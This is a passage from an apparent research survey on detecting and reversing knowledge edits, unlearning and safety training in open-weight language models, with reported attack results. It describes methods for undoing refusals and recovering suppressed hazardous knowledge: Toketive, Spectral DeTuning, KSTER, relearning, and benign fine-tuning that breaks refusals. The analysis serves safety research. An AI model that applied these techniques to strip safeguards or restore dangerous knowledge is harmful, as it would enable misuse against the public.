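Dropping whole pieces removes every edit they contain. If a developer corrected 950 outdated facts and suppressed 50 dangerous ones in the same matrix, an outsider might want to undo only the suppression. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to reverse edits to chosen facts only in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*.

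Their method keeps the strongest pieces but changes the vectors inside them. It multiplies each entry of each vector by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, and then rescales the vector to its original length. Training sets the gates so that the model answers prompts about the chosen facts as it would after bottom-rank approximation. A penalty discourages changes at tokens other than the last token of the subject, where ROME and related methods read the key. The idea is that each edit depends on relatively few entries, so the gates can weaken one edit without much effect on others.

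In the harder experiment, Jiang and colleagues made 1,000 edits and tried to undo 50 of them at once. In the table, "Undone" is the share of those 50 facts for which the model's next token after the attempt matched the original model's. "Kept" is the share of the other 950 for which it still matched the edited model's. SimIE is a method for making successive ROME edits that takes earlier edits into account. ZsRE is a second collection of facts, written as questions.

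| Facts and editing method | GPT2-XL, undone | GPT2-XL, kept | Llama 3 8B, undone | Llama 3 8B, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, SimIE | 92% | 36% | 81% | 63% |
| CounterFact, MEMIT | 79% | 61% | 30% | 28% |
| CounterFact, AlphaEdit | 80% | 76% | 55% | 44% |
| ZsRE, SimIE | 100% | 73% | 70% | 78% |
| ZsRE, MEMIT | 98% | 72% | 2% | 38% |
| ZsRE, AlphaEdit | 98% | 81% | 46% | 43% |

The method usually undid most of the chosen edits in GPT2-XL, but it also undid between a fifth and two thirds of the other edits. It was much less reliable on Llama 3. It did worst there on the model edited with MEMIT, but the 1,000 edits had probably already damaged that model, since its outputs were much further from the original's than in any other case.

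The task was easier with only 100 edits in the model. After ROME edits on CounterFact, the method undid 96% of 50 chosen edits in GPT2-XL and kept 74% of the rest. In Llama 3, it undid 76% and kept 84%. These tests used rephrased versions of the editing prompts, and the gates were also trained on rephrased prompts. On the exact editing prompts, where the edits were strongest, the model matched the original only 59% of the time for GPT2-XL and 46% for Llama 3, so much of the edit survived there.

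Jiang and colleagues also tried a simpler approach, using AlphaEdit to write the presumed original answers back in as new edits. In many cases it did about as well as the gates. After 1,000 edits on CounterFact, it generally preserved more of the other edits, but the gates often undid more of the edits chosen for reversal.

Both approaches take their target answers from bottom-rank approximation, so they inherit its errors. They also require the outsider to know which facts the developer edited. Like the earlier experiments, they count only the first token. Jiang and colleagues defend this by showing that the first token strongly influences the rest. When they forced edited models to begin with the original model's first token, 37% to 57% of the following tokens matched the original, which is a substantial effect but still leaves roughly half of the continuation different.

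### The same text in different tokens

An outsider can sometimes get the old answer without changing the weights, by splitting the prompt into tokens in an unusual way. A tokenizer normally splits a given text in one standard way, but the vocabulary usually allows many others. For example, "phone" might be one token, or "ph" followed by "one". A model can often still understand the unusual split, but the subject gets a slightly different key.

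The ROME formula shows why this matters. For an input with key x, the edit adds only a share s of the intended change:

s = (kᵀC⁻¹x) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The share is 1 when x is the key the editor used. In the two-by-two example, where k is (1, 2) and C is the identity matrix, an input of (2, 1) gets 80% of the change and an input of (2, −1) gets none. The old answer can reappear if an unusual split moves the key far enough to weaken the edit but leaves it close enough for the model to identify the subject.

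Baser and colleagues used this principle to build an attack, Toketive, which uses only the released model. They tested it on five models with 8 to 13 billion parameters and six editing and unlearning methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit. Across all combinations, 38.6% of unusual splits produced the answer from before the edit. The figure ranged from about 20% to 59%, and no method fully prevented recovery.

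Unusual splits also confuse unedited models, so the rate at which they produce the old answer after the edit should be compared with the rate before it. In one case, a MEMIT edit to Llama 3 reduced this rate from 70.1% to 43.8%, so it stopped only about a third of the splits that had worked before.

Given a prompt about a suspect fact, Toketive first judges whether someone has edited the fact and then tries to reconstruct the old answer. Its average F1 score for detection, which combines the share of edited facts it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, was 84.2%. The original answer was the most common alternative for 60.9% of facts and among the five most common for 74.5%. This last figure ranged from 39% on one set of general-knowledge questions to 93% on one set about real authors.

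For comparison, Baser and colleagues adapted the gradient test from FUMA, the method described in the previous section, to judge one fact at a time without a list of candidates. In most settings it flagged nearly every fact, edited or not, so it was useless as a detector.

Toketive has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Its F1 score understates the problem because the tests used equal numbers of edited and unedited facts. On CounterFact, the attack caught 87% of edits to Llama 3 and wrongly flagged 15% of unedited facts. If 10 facts in a list of 1,000 were edited, those rates would give about nine correct detections and 150 false alarms.

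The attack covers only methods that locate a fact in the weights and edit it there. Baser and colleagues exclude edits made by fine-tuning, and cite the paper that introduced RMU as one example. They argue that fine-tuning mainly suppresses an answer without removing the knowledge, and that it does more damage elsewhere. In their own comparison, fine-tuning blocked unusual splits more effectively but disturbed related facts 5.2 times as much. Their proposed defence, which repeats the edit for splits that get around it, causes similar damage. The attack's success is therefore a reason to be wary of MEMIT and AlphaEdit, but it is little evidence about a model whose developer used RMU or trained it to refuse.

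### Additive and destructive edits

All these methods rely on some of the original behaviour surviving the edit, and how much survives depends on the type of edit. Anyone who learns the ΔW of an additive edit can subtract it to recover the original weights. For a rank-one edit to a matrix with 4,096 rows and 16,384 columns, that means finding 20,479 independent numbers. This is a lot, but the matrix has 67 million entries, and the edit leaves nearly all the information in them intact.

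Projection, W′ = (I − rrᵀ)W, deletes the row of 16,384 numbers given by rᵀW, and knowing r doesn't bring them back. If c is any list of 16,384 numbers, then

(I − rrᵀ)(W′ + rcᵀ) = W′

so every choice of c gives a possible original. In the toy example, a first row of (7, −3) would have become (0, 0) just as (4, 0) did.

How easy an edit is to detect therefore doesn't determine whether it can be reversed exactly. A projection can be easy to spot but impossible to reverse exactly from the edited matrix. Someone who isolated an additive edit could reverse it completely, even though such an edit can be almost invisible in a single checkpoint.

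ROME falls between the two. If a stands for C⁻¹k / (kᵀC⁻¹k), the ROME formula can be rewritten as:

W′ = W(I − kaᵀ) + vaᵀ

The first term deletes the matrix's response to the key k, and the second writes the new value v in its place. An outsider who guesses the subject can compute k and estimate a, because the edit leaves the earlier layers unchanged. But the old value, Wk, is no longer in the matrix, except for any trace that the editor's search left in v. The outsider could restore it by subtraction only if they knew the full ΔW. Bottom-rank approximation and Toketive avoid this problem by using information about the subject that remains in the rest of the model.

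The same may be possible after a projection, since other matrices can still write along r unless the developer edited them too. Bottom-rank approximation is unlikely to help, because it removes the components with the largest singular values, and a projection shows up among the smallest. Neither Youssef and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues tested projection edits, so this expectation is based only on the algebra.

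### From single facts to a safety edit

Almost every edit in these experiments replaced one short answer with another. Even the batches of 1,000 edits changed separate facts, each with its own subject. The unlearning tests for Toketive also replaced answers, using a fixed reply such as "unknown". None of the experiments tried to restore a model's willingness to answer harmful requests or its score on a test of hazardous knowledge such as WMDP.

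A safety edit may be harder to reverse in this way because it can be weaker than a ROME edit. ROME puts a whole new answer into one rank-one change, which makes the change stand out. Reversal is much harder when an editing method disturbs the matrix less, as the AlphaEdit results show. RMU spreads its change over three layers with no limit on rank, and nothing in its loss function concentrates that change in the strongest components of the weight matrices. A merged LoRA has a limited rank, but it may still be too weak to appear in those components.

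Dangerous knowledge also consists of more than single answers. If a procedure depends on 20 facts and someone misusing the model has an independent 80% chance of recovering each one (the best rate for Llama 3), they would recover all 20 only about 1% of the time. They could fill some gaps from other sources, but would first have to notice which answers were wrong, and the examples from Youssef and colleagues show that a wrong answer can closely resemble the right one.

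Refusals might be easier to reverse than edits to single facts. A model that starts to comply with a request often continues, so restoring a refusing model's original behaviour may not require recovering thousands of separate facts exactly. If a few strong components of the edited matrices held the change, removing them could have a broad effect. The experiments with single facts can't show whether refusal edits are concentrated in this way.

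## How much more do sibling models or a public base model reveal?

An outsider with a single checkpoint depends on the edit standing out from everything the model learned in pretraining. Subtracting a second, related checkpoint can remove most of that background, even if that checkpoint isn't the original model and the developer has edited it too.

### Recovering a shared base from its siblings

Suppose a developer starts with two copies of a secret matrix W and merges a different rank-8 LoRA into each. Subtracting one released matrix from the other gives:

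W′₁ − W′₂ = (W + B₁A₁) − (W + B₂A₂) = B₁A₁ − B₂A₂

The secret matrix cancels in the difference, leaving only the B₁A₁ and B₂A₂ terms. Every row of B₁A₁ is a combination of the eight rows of A₁, and every row of B₂A₂ is a combination of the eight rows of A₂. Each row of the difference is therefore a combination of these 16 rows, so the difference has rank at most 16.

Horwitz and colleagues use this fact to work out the rank of each LoRA. If the pairwise differences between three siblings have ranks of 40, 72 and 96, and the LoRAs share no directions, the individual ranks must be 8, 32 and 64, the only three numbers with those pairwise sums. With more siblings, a standard optimization finds the smallest ranks that fit every pair. This gave the right ranks in all of the hundreds of combinations they tried. The comparison also exposes a model that doesn't belong to the family. When they added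 a descendant of Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator, to a set descended from version 1.5, its difference from each of the others had full rank.

Knowing the ranks of the changes is not enough to find W. If two siblings each add a rank-one change to a two-by-two matrix W, and their difference has rows (1, 0) and (0, −1), the first change could have rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and the second (0, 0) and (0, 1). But for any number c, a first change with rows (1, −c) and (0, 0) and a second with rows (0, −c) and (0, 1) also have rank one and give the same difference. Each c implies a different W. More siblings narrow the choice, because subtracting the same W from each of them must leave a low-rank remainder.

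Spectral DeTuning, the method that Horwitz and colleagues published in 2024, searches for such a W by alternating between two estimates:

1. Take the average of the siblings as a first guess at W.
2. Subtract the guess from each sibling, apply SVD to the result, and keep only the r strongest pieces, where r is the rank of that sibling's LoRA. This is an estimate of the LoRA.
3. Subtract each estimated LoRA from its sibling and average the results to get a better guess at W.
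4. Repeat the second and third steps until the guess stops changing.

The search works better if it starts with a rank limit of one and raises it in stages, so it estimates the strongest directions first. With this schedule, more than 95% of Stable Diffusion's layers reached a squared error of 10⁻¹⁶ or less, compared with under 40% without it.

Horwitz and colleagues tested the method on a vision transformer (ViT) image classifier, Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the language model Mistral-7B. They fine-tuned Mistral first on conversations and then with DPO. The table shows the typical squared error per weight, compared with the true weights before fine-tuning.

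| Model | Siblings used | Error of one sibling | Error of their average | Error after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 5 | 10⁻⁴·⁶ | 10⁻⁵·² | 10⁻¹⁵·⁹ |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5 | 10⁻⁶·⁹ | 10⁻⁷·⁵ | 10⁻¹⁷·⁸ |
| Mistral-7B, conversations | 12 | 10⁻⁸·⁷ | 10⁻⁹·³ | 10⁻¹⁶·⁵ |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 8 | 10⁻⁹·⁹ | 10⁻¹⁰·⁸ | 10⁻²²·¹ |

By their definition, this is exact reversal for any reasonable precision, and recovering the weights also restored the behaviour. Stable Diffusion produced almost the same images as before fine-tuning, and Mistral gave very similar answers. The method needs no training data and doesn't run the model. It recovered Mistral in under five minutes on a cluster of ordinary desktop graphics cards. An outsider can also tell whether it has worked, because the part of the siblings' weights that the estimates fail to explain correlates almost perfectly with the true error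 (0.994).

The Stable Diffusion test is more realistic because its LoRAs came from strangers on a public marketplace. Horwitz and colleagues trained the Mistral siblings themselves, each on a random 80% of the same data. They also seem to have used more precise weights than many developers release. Rounding to a common 16-bit format can shift a weight of 0.02 by up to 0.00006, while DPO had changed a typical Mistral weight by only about 0.00001. After such rounding, recovery errors could not be as small as those in the table, although a rougher recovery might still restore the old behaviour.

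The number of siblings needed grows with the rank of the LoRAs. In a test on the ViT with a fixed number of siblings, raising the rank from 8 to 32 increased the error from 10⁻¹⁵·⁶ to 10⁻⁴·⁸, which is about as bad as not attempting recovery. Full fine-tuning is harder still because it doesn't limit the rank of the differences, so every candidate for W leaves equally acceptable remainders. Averaging the siblings still works in principle, but in the ViT experiment it reduced the squared error only about fourfold. Horwitz and colleagues leave full fine-tuning as an open problem and call it probably the hardest case.

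Spectral DeTuning's creators expected later methods to need fewer sibling models, but none seems to have replaced it. In *LoREnc*, Ahn, Kwon and colleagues (2026) still call it the state-of-the-art method for recovering weights and use it as the attack to test a new defence.

### Which siblings help

Spectral DeTuning recovers the weights that sibling models share, which may include the safety edit. If a developer edits a model before releasing it, even a thousand public LoRA fine-tunes of that release can be used to recover only the edited weights. The same is true if the developer adds an identical edit to every version before publishing, because subtracting one version from another cancels the edit along with the base.

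The siblings therefore have to branch off before the edit. A developer might, for example, keep one capable model private and release a general assistant, a coding assistant and several others, each made with its own LoRA that includes safety training. In 2024 Horwitz and colleagues knew of no family of large models built this way. They warned that one could appear because developers were already releasing models in several versions, as Meta did with Llama 2 and Code Llama, and LoRA was becoming a common way to make them.

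Even in that case, the method would undo everything each LoRA changed. If a developer used one LoRA to teach a model both to write code and to refuse harmful requests, the outsider would recover the model as it was before it learned either.

### Naming the edited facts from two versions

Sun and colleagues developed an attack called KSTER that lets an outsider with both the original and the edited model find out what the developer chose to hide. It works on edits made with ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit.

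The attack relies on the matrix C in the editing formulas, which summarises the keys of ordinary text. ROME's change has the form (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, divided by a number, so its rows don't lie along the subject's key k but along a distorted version of it, C⁻¹k. Multiplying the weight difference by C removes the distortion:

ΔWC = (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Every row is now a multiple of k. For example, suppose the key is (1, 2) and C has rows (4, 0) and (0, 1). The rows of the edit are then multiples of (0.25, 2), which is much closer in direction to (0, 1) than to the key. Multiplying the first entry by 4 and the second by 1 recovers (1, 2).

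The same step works for a batch of edits. Sun and colleagues rearrange the MEMIT formula to show that

ΔWC = R(I + KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹Kᵀ

where the columns of K are the subjects' keys. Each row of ΔWC is a combination of those keys. The outsider can't separate the keys from one another in this way, but does learn the small set of directions that contains them all.

KSTER then checks a list of candidate subjects against those directions. The rank of ΔW gives the number of edited facts, N, and SVD of ΔWC gives N input directions, which form the columns of a matrix V. The attacker puts each candidate into a generic sentence, runs the original model to obtain its key k, and calculates

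ρ = ‖Vᵀk‖ / ‖k‖

This score is 1 if the key lies entirely within the edited directions and 0 if it lies entirely outside them. The attacker selects the N candidates with the highest scores. A generic sentence is good enough because the key depends mostly on the subject and hardly on the words around it.

Next, the attacker looks for the edited prompt. Editing usually makes a model assign very high probability to its new answer, so the entropy H of its next-token probabilities, a measure of uncertainty, should fall sharply for that prompt and much less for others. KSTER ranks candidate prompts by (H before − H after) / H after. Finally, the attacker gives the subject and prompt to the original model and reads its answer.

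The table shows the results for batches of 100 edits to Llama 3 8B. The figures for prompts and original answers are for MEMIT.

| What the attacker found | CounterFact | ZsRE |
|---|---|---|
| Edited subjects, MEMIT | 99% | 99% |
| Edited subjects, AlphaEdit | 99% | 99% |
| Edited subjects from outputs alone, MEMIT | 68% | 69% |
| Edited subjects from outputs alone, AlphaEdit | 45% | 43% |
| The right prompt, ranked first | 51% | 33% |
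| The right prompt, in the top 20 | 94% | 76% |
| The original answer, ranked first | 32% | 7% |
| The original answer, in the top 20 | 74% | 42% |

The third and fourth rows come from a simpler attack that compares only the two models' outputs. With ten MEMIT edits on CounterFact, it scored 96%, almost as high as the weight-based attack. In larger batches, the effects of different edits overlap, and the weight-based attack does better.

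AlphaEdit's edits are as exposed as MEMIT's in this comparison, although they were far harder to reverse or trace from the edited matrix alone. Subtracting the older weights removes the rest of the matrix, which had masked the edits. A developer who chose AlphaEdit because it disturbs the model less would gain no secrecy once the older version was public.

Finding the exact prompt is less reliable, partly because an edit can also affect similar sentences. In one failure, the edited prompt was about where the band Anaal Nathrakh "was created". The edit also lowered the model's entropy on several other sentences linking the band to a place, such as where it "was developed", and these ranked above the real prompt. In other failures, the edit raised the entropy of the model's answer, while the test looks for a drop.

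The 99% depends on the generous assumptions that the attacker knows the editing method and its settings, and has lists of subjects and prompts that include the right ones. The matrix C is a smaller obstacle, since an estimate from 100 samples of public text worked as well against MEMIT as one from 100,000. A list of names is realistic if the developer removed personal data about public figures. For hazardous biology, an attacker could compile a list of pathogens and toxins, but would miss any subject they hadn't thought of. A developer can also mix decoy subjects into the edit to mislead this kind of search.

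KSTER also needs a formula that connects ΔW to the subjects, and RMU, circuit breakers and ordinary fine-tuning have none. Other attacks instead treat the change in weights as a record of the training gradients. *How Secure is Forgetting?* (2025), a survey, describes attackers who have both the original and the unlearned network and use this record to reconstruct features of the erased examples. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) has the more ambitious goal of answering any question in plain language about how two models differ. So far, this work has concentrated on changes simple enough to describe in the answer to a single question.

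### Finding an erased subject

WeightWatch flags inputs that line up unusually strongly with the main directions of a weight difference. It doesn't need an editing formula or a list of subjects. Zhong and Raghunathan tried it on three published models that other researchers had modified. One had been trained on text with altered facts to unlearn the Harry Potter books, another had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity through RMU, and the third had circuit breakers against harmful content.

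To set the normal ranges, they used about 30,000 everyday conversations for each model, after filtering out any on the removed subject. They then asked each model questions on that subject and checked both the questions and the responses.

| What the developers removed | Model before removal | Outputs flagged on that subject | False alarms on everyday conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | Llama 2 7B Instruct | 91% | 1.8% |
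| Hazardous biology and cybersecurity (RMU) | Zephyr 7B β | 36% | 0.7% |
| Harmful content (circuit breakers) | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 95% | 0.9% |

Filtering the conversations could make a question about Harry Potter look unusual even if nobody had edited the model, because the sample would contain nothing similar. The MMLU results are evidence against this. MMLU questions cover dozens of academic subjects that seldom come up in everyday conversation, yet WeightWatch flagged under 1% of them.

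The RMU model was by far the hardest to read. Zhong and Raghunathan don't explain why, but its edit covers only three layers, which leaves far fewer directions to monitor, and the edit isn't low-rank by design, as it is in the circuit breaker models. The test missed nearly two thirds of the outputs related to the hazardous knowledge that most concerns developers, even with the right model for comparison. Zhong and Raghunathan could still use the directions it found to restore part of the erased knowledge.

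An outsider doesn't always need to guess the subject in advance. In a separate experiment, Zhong and Raghunathan ran 50,000 ordinary conversations through each model and read the ones that gave the most extreme values along each direction. Many of those from the first model were about Harry Potter. In those from the other two, the models had produced strings of nonsense, which also showed which questions they could no longer handle. This works only if the removed subject comes up in the sample. A sample of 50,000 conversations probably includes a few about Harry Potter but may include none about enhancing a particular virus.

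### Traces of narrow training

Training on a narrow subject can leave a trace even when the model is reading about something else. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 pieces of random web text. They subtracted the earlier model's activations from the later model's in a middle layer, at each of the first five tokens, and averaged the results over all the texts:

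δ = average of (h after − h before)

Even on random text, this average pointed towards the training data, whereas it should be close to zero if fine-tuning affected only its own subject. When Minder and colleagues translated δ into tokens for a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes, the tokens included "culinary" and "masterful". They also added an amplified δ to a model's activations while it was writing. Asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, a model fine-tuned to favour cats began offering a "cozy cat coffee".

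They tested 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts, some had trained on bad advice, and others had to keep a word secret in a game. An AI agent based on GPT-5 received the translated tokens and samples of amplified text, and could ask each model five questions. It identified the general aim of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could ask 50 questions but saw none of the activation results identified it for 39%.

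The likely cause is overfitting. When every training example concerns cakes, the model can lower its loss by shifting its activations toward cakes on every input. Minder and colleagues tested this by replacing the part of the activations along δ with the earlier model's values. The fine-tuned models then got worse at predicting their training data, and two of the three tested got better at predicting ordinary text.

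Varied training data weakens the trace. Adding one piece of ordinary web text for every ten training examples reduced it substantially, and when the two were mixed equally, the agents could no longer reliably identify the aim of the training for any model. The web text also made the models learn the intended facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B. Training that turned a model into a general assistant left little or no trace.

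In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) made the test more sensitive by comparing outputs instead of activations. At each position in a random text, they listed the tokens whose scores fine-tuning had raised most, then counted how often each token appeared across the lists. A word such as "cake" may never become likely enough for the model to write it in unrelated text, but its score can still rise at thousands of positions. The method found more relevant tokens than the activation method at every mixture of training data and ordinary text they tried, including one with twice as much ordinary text as training data. In models with deliberately planted biases, it pointed to more than a third of those biases.

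All these models had learned something new, whereas a safety edit usually takes something away. The closest match among safety edits is a model fine-tuned only on refusals of questions about pathogens, which might well carry a trace of that subject into unrelated text. RMU is a poorer match, because the second part of its loss penalises any change in the activations on ordinary text, which is what Minder and colleagues measure. The penalty doesn't remove every trace, since Chen and colleagues found faint marks of RMU in answers to unrelated questions, but recognising them took a trained classifier. A list of rising tokens also doesn't directly show what a model has lost. An outsider would have to look at the tokens whose scores fell, and neither study tests how well that works.

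### When the reference is only a base model

In most of these experiments, the researchers had the model from immediately before the change. An outsider is more likely to have only the public base model, and the weight difference between that and the released model includes assistant training as well as the edit.

Subtracting the base model still helps a great deal. In the earlier example of a random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-one edit needed a strength above 1.28 to stand out. If assistant training changed each weight by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.001, subtracting the base would lower that threshold to 0.001 × √4,096 = 0.064, one twentieth of the original. This calculation is idealised because real assistant training is not random noise, and it adds strong directions of its own that an outsider could mistake for a safety edit.

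A late and narrow change can remain detectable despite this extra training. Minder and colleagues repeated their test on ten of the models with false facts, comparing each with the pretrained base model instead of the assistant it started from. The trace was weaker, but the agent identified the training about as well as before. In the WeightWatch test described earlier, Zhong and Raghunathan compared the five trojaned models with the pretrained Llama 2 7B. The difference therefore included the models' refusal training as well as the trojan, but the method still caught almost every triggered prompt.

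A safety edit with a broader target may be much harder to pick out. Zhong and Raghunathan also compared three ordinary assistants, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with their public base models. They ran a million conversations through each assistant and had GPT-5.1 describe what the most extreme conversations for each direction had in common.

| Word in the description | OLMo | Qwen | Llama |
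|---|---|---|---|
| "refusal" | 1.6% | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| "math" or "formula" | 1.5% | 2.1% | 5.3% |
| "emoji" | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| "multilingual" | 49.8% | 66.5% | 47.1% |

The comparison revealed real habits. After finding directions related to emoji in Qwen, Zhong and Raghunathan tested the three models on 50 prompts that suited emoji. Qwen used emoji in half its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Directions related to refusals are visible too, but they make up a small part of the total, and the comparison does not show whether they came from a final safety edit or from general training as an assistant.

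The absence of a direction for a topic is also weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it. OLMo's developers publish its fine-tuning data, so Zhong and Raghunathan could check it. Between 1.7% and 3.7% of the examples they sampled were political, yet none of the directions' descriptions mentioned politics. If the same is true of safety training, this method could miss a modest amount of it.

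*WARP* (2026) tries to estimate what share of the fine-tuning data came from each source, based on how the weights changed. It has done this for small models such as BERT and GPT-2, so it is not yet evidence that an outsider could measure the share of safety data behind a modern assistant.

### How often is the original missing?

No one seems to have published a count of how many open-weight releases have a usable reference. Horwitz and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers usually publish only the version trained to be safe. But the three assistants that Zhong and Raghunathan examined all have public base models, as does the Mistral model that Horwitz and colleagues used. Zhong and Raghunathan say only that the base weights are not always available.

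Reference models are most often available for models that someone other than the original developer has altered. In July 2025, Hugging Face held more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and more than 1,000 of Qwen 2.5 7B. If the uploader names the public model they started from, or outsiders can identify it by comparing weights, anyone can subtract its weights from those of the altered version. Unlearning researchers can often use the true original for the same reason, because they started from a public model.

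The position is different when the developer makes the edit before release.

| How the edited model became public | Likely reference | What subtraction shows |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits a public model and uploads the result | The original | The edit |
| The developer replaces a public model with a corrected version | The original, in older copies | The edit |
| The developer turns a public base model into an assistant and edits it last | The base model | The edit mixed with assistant training |
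| The developer edits the base model, then publishes it and an assistant made from it | The edited base model | Assistant training only |
| The developer edits a private model and publishes nothing related | None | Nothing |

In the fourth case, the edit is present in both public models, so subtracting one from the other cancels it out. Every method in this section could then fail to detect the edit, and an outsider who assumed the public base model was untouched would wrongly conclude that the developer had removed nothing.

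Developers who remove knowledge have a strong reason to choose one of the arrangements in the last two rows. If the public base model still contains the pathogen knowledge, a misuser can start from that model instead of finding and reversing the edit in the assistant. The edit keeps the knowledge from misusers only if the developer withholds the base model or edits it too. Outsiders are therefore most likely to lack a reference model for comparison in the cases where removing the knowledge could do some good.

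Refusals are different, because a pretrained base model has not yet learned to refuse. Developers such as Meta publish these models, so outsiders can use them as a reference to study how an assistant's refusals came about. Outsiders can also use the base model itself to avoid those refusals, although it lacks the rest of the assistant's training too.

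## Does an outsider need to find the edit to undo its effect?

An outsider who wants the pathogen knowledge back doesn't need to know which matrices the developer changed. They already know which subject they care about, so they can train the released model further and use a public question set to check whether it starts answering again. If that works, the developer gains little by making the edit hard to detect.

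An outsider can undo a model's refusals without finding the edit that produced them. Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless examples broke a model's refusals even when they froze the weights most relevant to safety. Further training also brings back much unlearned knowledge, though the amount depends on the unlearning method and the training data.

### Relearning after unlearning

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, tested how lasting unlearning is by briefly retraining the unlearned models on no more text than they were meant to forget. They call this relearning. In their main experiments, they had Yi-6B unlearn research abstracts and computer code in up to 100 successive requests.

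One of the methods was gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to raise the model's loss on the unwanted text. At a moderate strength, it cut accuracy on that text from 78.9% to 9.1%, and relearning brought it back to 80.0%. At a much higher strength, accuracy fell to zero and relearning recovered only 2.1%. Only the higher strength really removed what the model had learned, even though accuracy was low after unlearning at both strengths.

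Xu and colleagues looked for the difference in the models' activations, using several measures:

- Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a layer's activations vary most. PCA similarity is the cosine between the strongest direction before and after unlearning. PCA distance is how far the average activation has moved in the plane of the original model's two strongest directions, averaged over all layers.
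- Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two tables, K before unlearning and L after it, which record how alike the activations are for each pair of inputs. It equals tr(KL) / √(tr(K²) tr(L²)), where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This is the cosine between the two tables, so it is 1 if the model still groups inputs in the same way.
- Fisher information is the average squared gradient of the model's log-probability with respect to each weight. It shows how sensitive the model's predictions are to that weight.

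Relearning reduced the PCA distance from 11.5 to 1.4 after the moderate unlearning, but only from 133 to 105 after the severe unlearning. A large distance before relearning therefore predicted poor recovery. But an outsider with only the released checkpoint can't calculate the PCA distance or CKA, because both require the original model's activations.

The training text also mattered. In the next experiment, gradient ascent first reduced Yi-6B's accuracy on the unwanted text from 78.9% to zero. The table shows its accuracy on that text after relearning with different kinds and amounts of data.

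| Amount of data, relative to the forgotten text | Forgotten text | Text the model was meant to keep | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Even unrelated text restored most of the lost accuracy, but it took far more text to do so. Methods that changed the weights little or not at all, such as rounding them to four bits or using jailbreak prompts, recovered at most 0.03%.

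Part of this recovery probably comes from repairing general damage. Gradient ascent had also ruined the model's predictions on the text it was meant to keep, and a model that regains its general ability to predict English and code will predict almost any abstract better. The RMU results better represent a realistic safety edit. A mild version cut accuracy to 48.9% on the unwanted text and from 65.5% to 58.6% on the rest. Relearning raised these to 79.8% and 64.6%.

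Xu and colleagues also found a case in which relearning recovered little. They used the WAGLE method to restrict unlearning to the most influential weights, which reduced accuracy on the unwanted text to 27.8%. Relearning on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. They call this "seemingly irreversible", and "seemingly" is needed because they report no attempt to relearn from the unwanted text itself. The edit also lowered accuracy on the text the model was meant to keep by 14 percentage points.

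### Why harmless text can revive knowledge

Training on one text changes a model's predictions about others because they depend on many of the same weights. After a small training step of size η on a text z, the log-probability of an answer y to a question x changes by approximately:

η ∇log p(y|x) · ∇log p(z)

Each ∇ is a gradient, the list of weight changes that would raise that probability fastest. Suppose a model has two weights and the gradient for a suppressed answer is (3, 1). Training on an ordinary biology text with gradient (2, 0) raises the answer's probability, because the dot product of the two gradients is positive (3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6). Training on a text with gradient (−1, 3) doesn't change the answer's probability, because the dot product is zero.

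*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses this idea to explain relearning. Suppressed knowledge returns if training on new text raises the probability of answers that contain it more than the probability of the alternatives, even if the text never mentions the missing facts. The theory covers unlearning methods such as gradient ascent and NPO, but only for knowledge that a model gained in fine-tuning, and most hazardous biology knowledge comes from pretraining. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that the overlap comes mainly from similar sentence structure, so text on a different subject could still revive the knowledge if its sentences are structured like the forgotten ones.

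Edits to single facts can also fade during ordinary training. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, edited models with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and MEND, then fine-tuned them on everyday reasoning questions or questions that require several facts. After 1,000 AlphaEdit changes to Llama 2, the new answers were correct 93% of the time. Fine-tuning on reasoning questions with LoRA reduced this to 50%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit is vulnerable because it writes into directions that the model's other knowledge barely uses, so later training can overwrite the edits without any penalty. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, likewise found that models forget edited facts much more easily than facts learned in pretraining.

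Fine-tuning can remove an edited answer without restoring the original one. One model originally said that the engraver Laurent Cars had worked in Paris. An edit changed the answer to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model said London.

### Is the knowledge suppressed or absent?

Training on other material can bring back suppressed knowledge because the weights still hold enough of it, whereas absent knowledge has to be taught from scratch. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* distinguishes the two cases by giving the same extra training to the unlearned model and to a second model that never saw the forgotten data. If only the unlearned model starts answering correctly, the knowledge must already have been in its weights.

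*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) came close to this comparison with 6.9-billion-parameter models trained from scratch. The researchers trained some on ordinary data and then added circuit breakers to block hazardous biology, and trained others on data with that material filtered out. When they trained both kinds further on general encyclopedia articles, the circuit breakers quickly stopped working, but the biology scores of the models trained on filtered data did not improve. The articles evidently revived knowledge in the first group without teaching it to the second.

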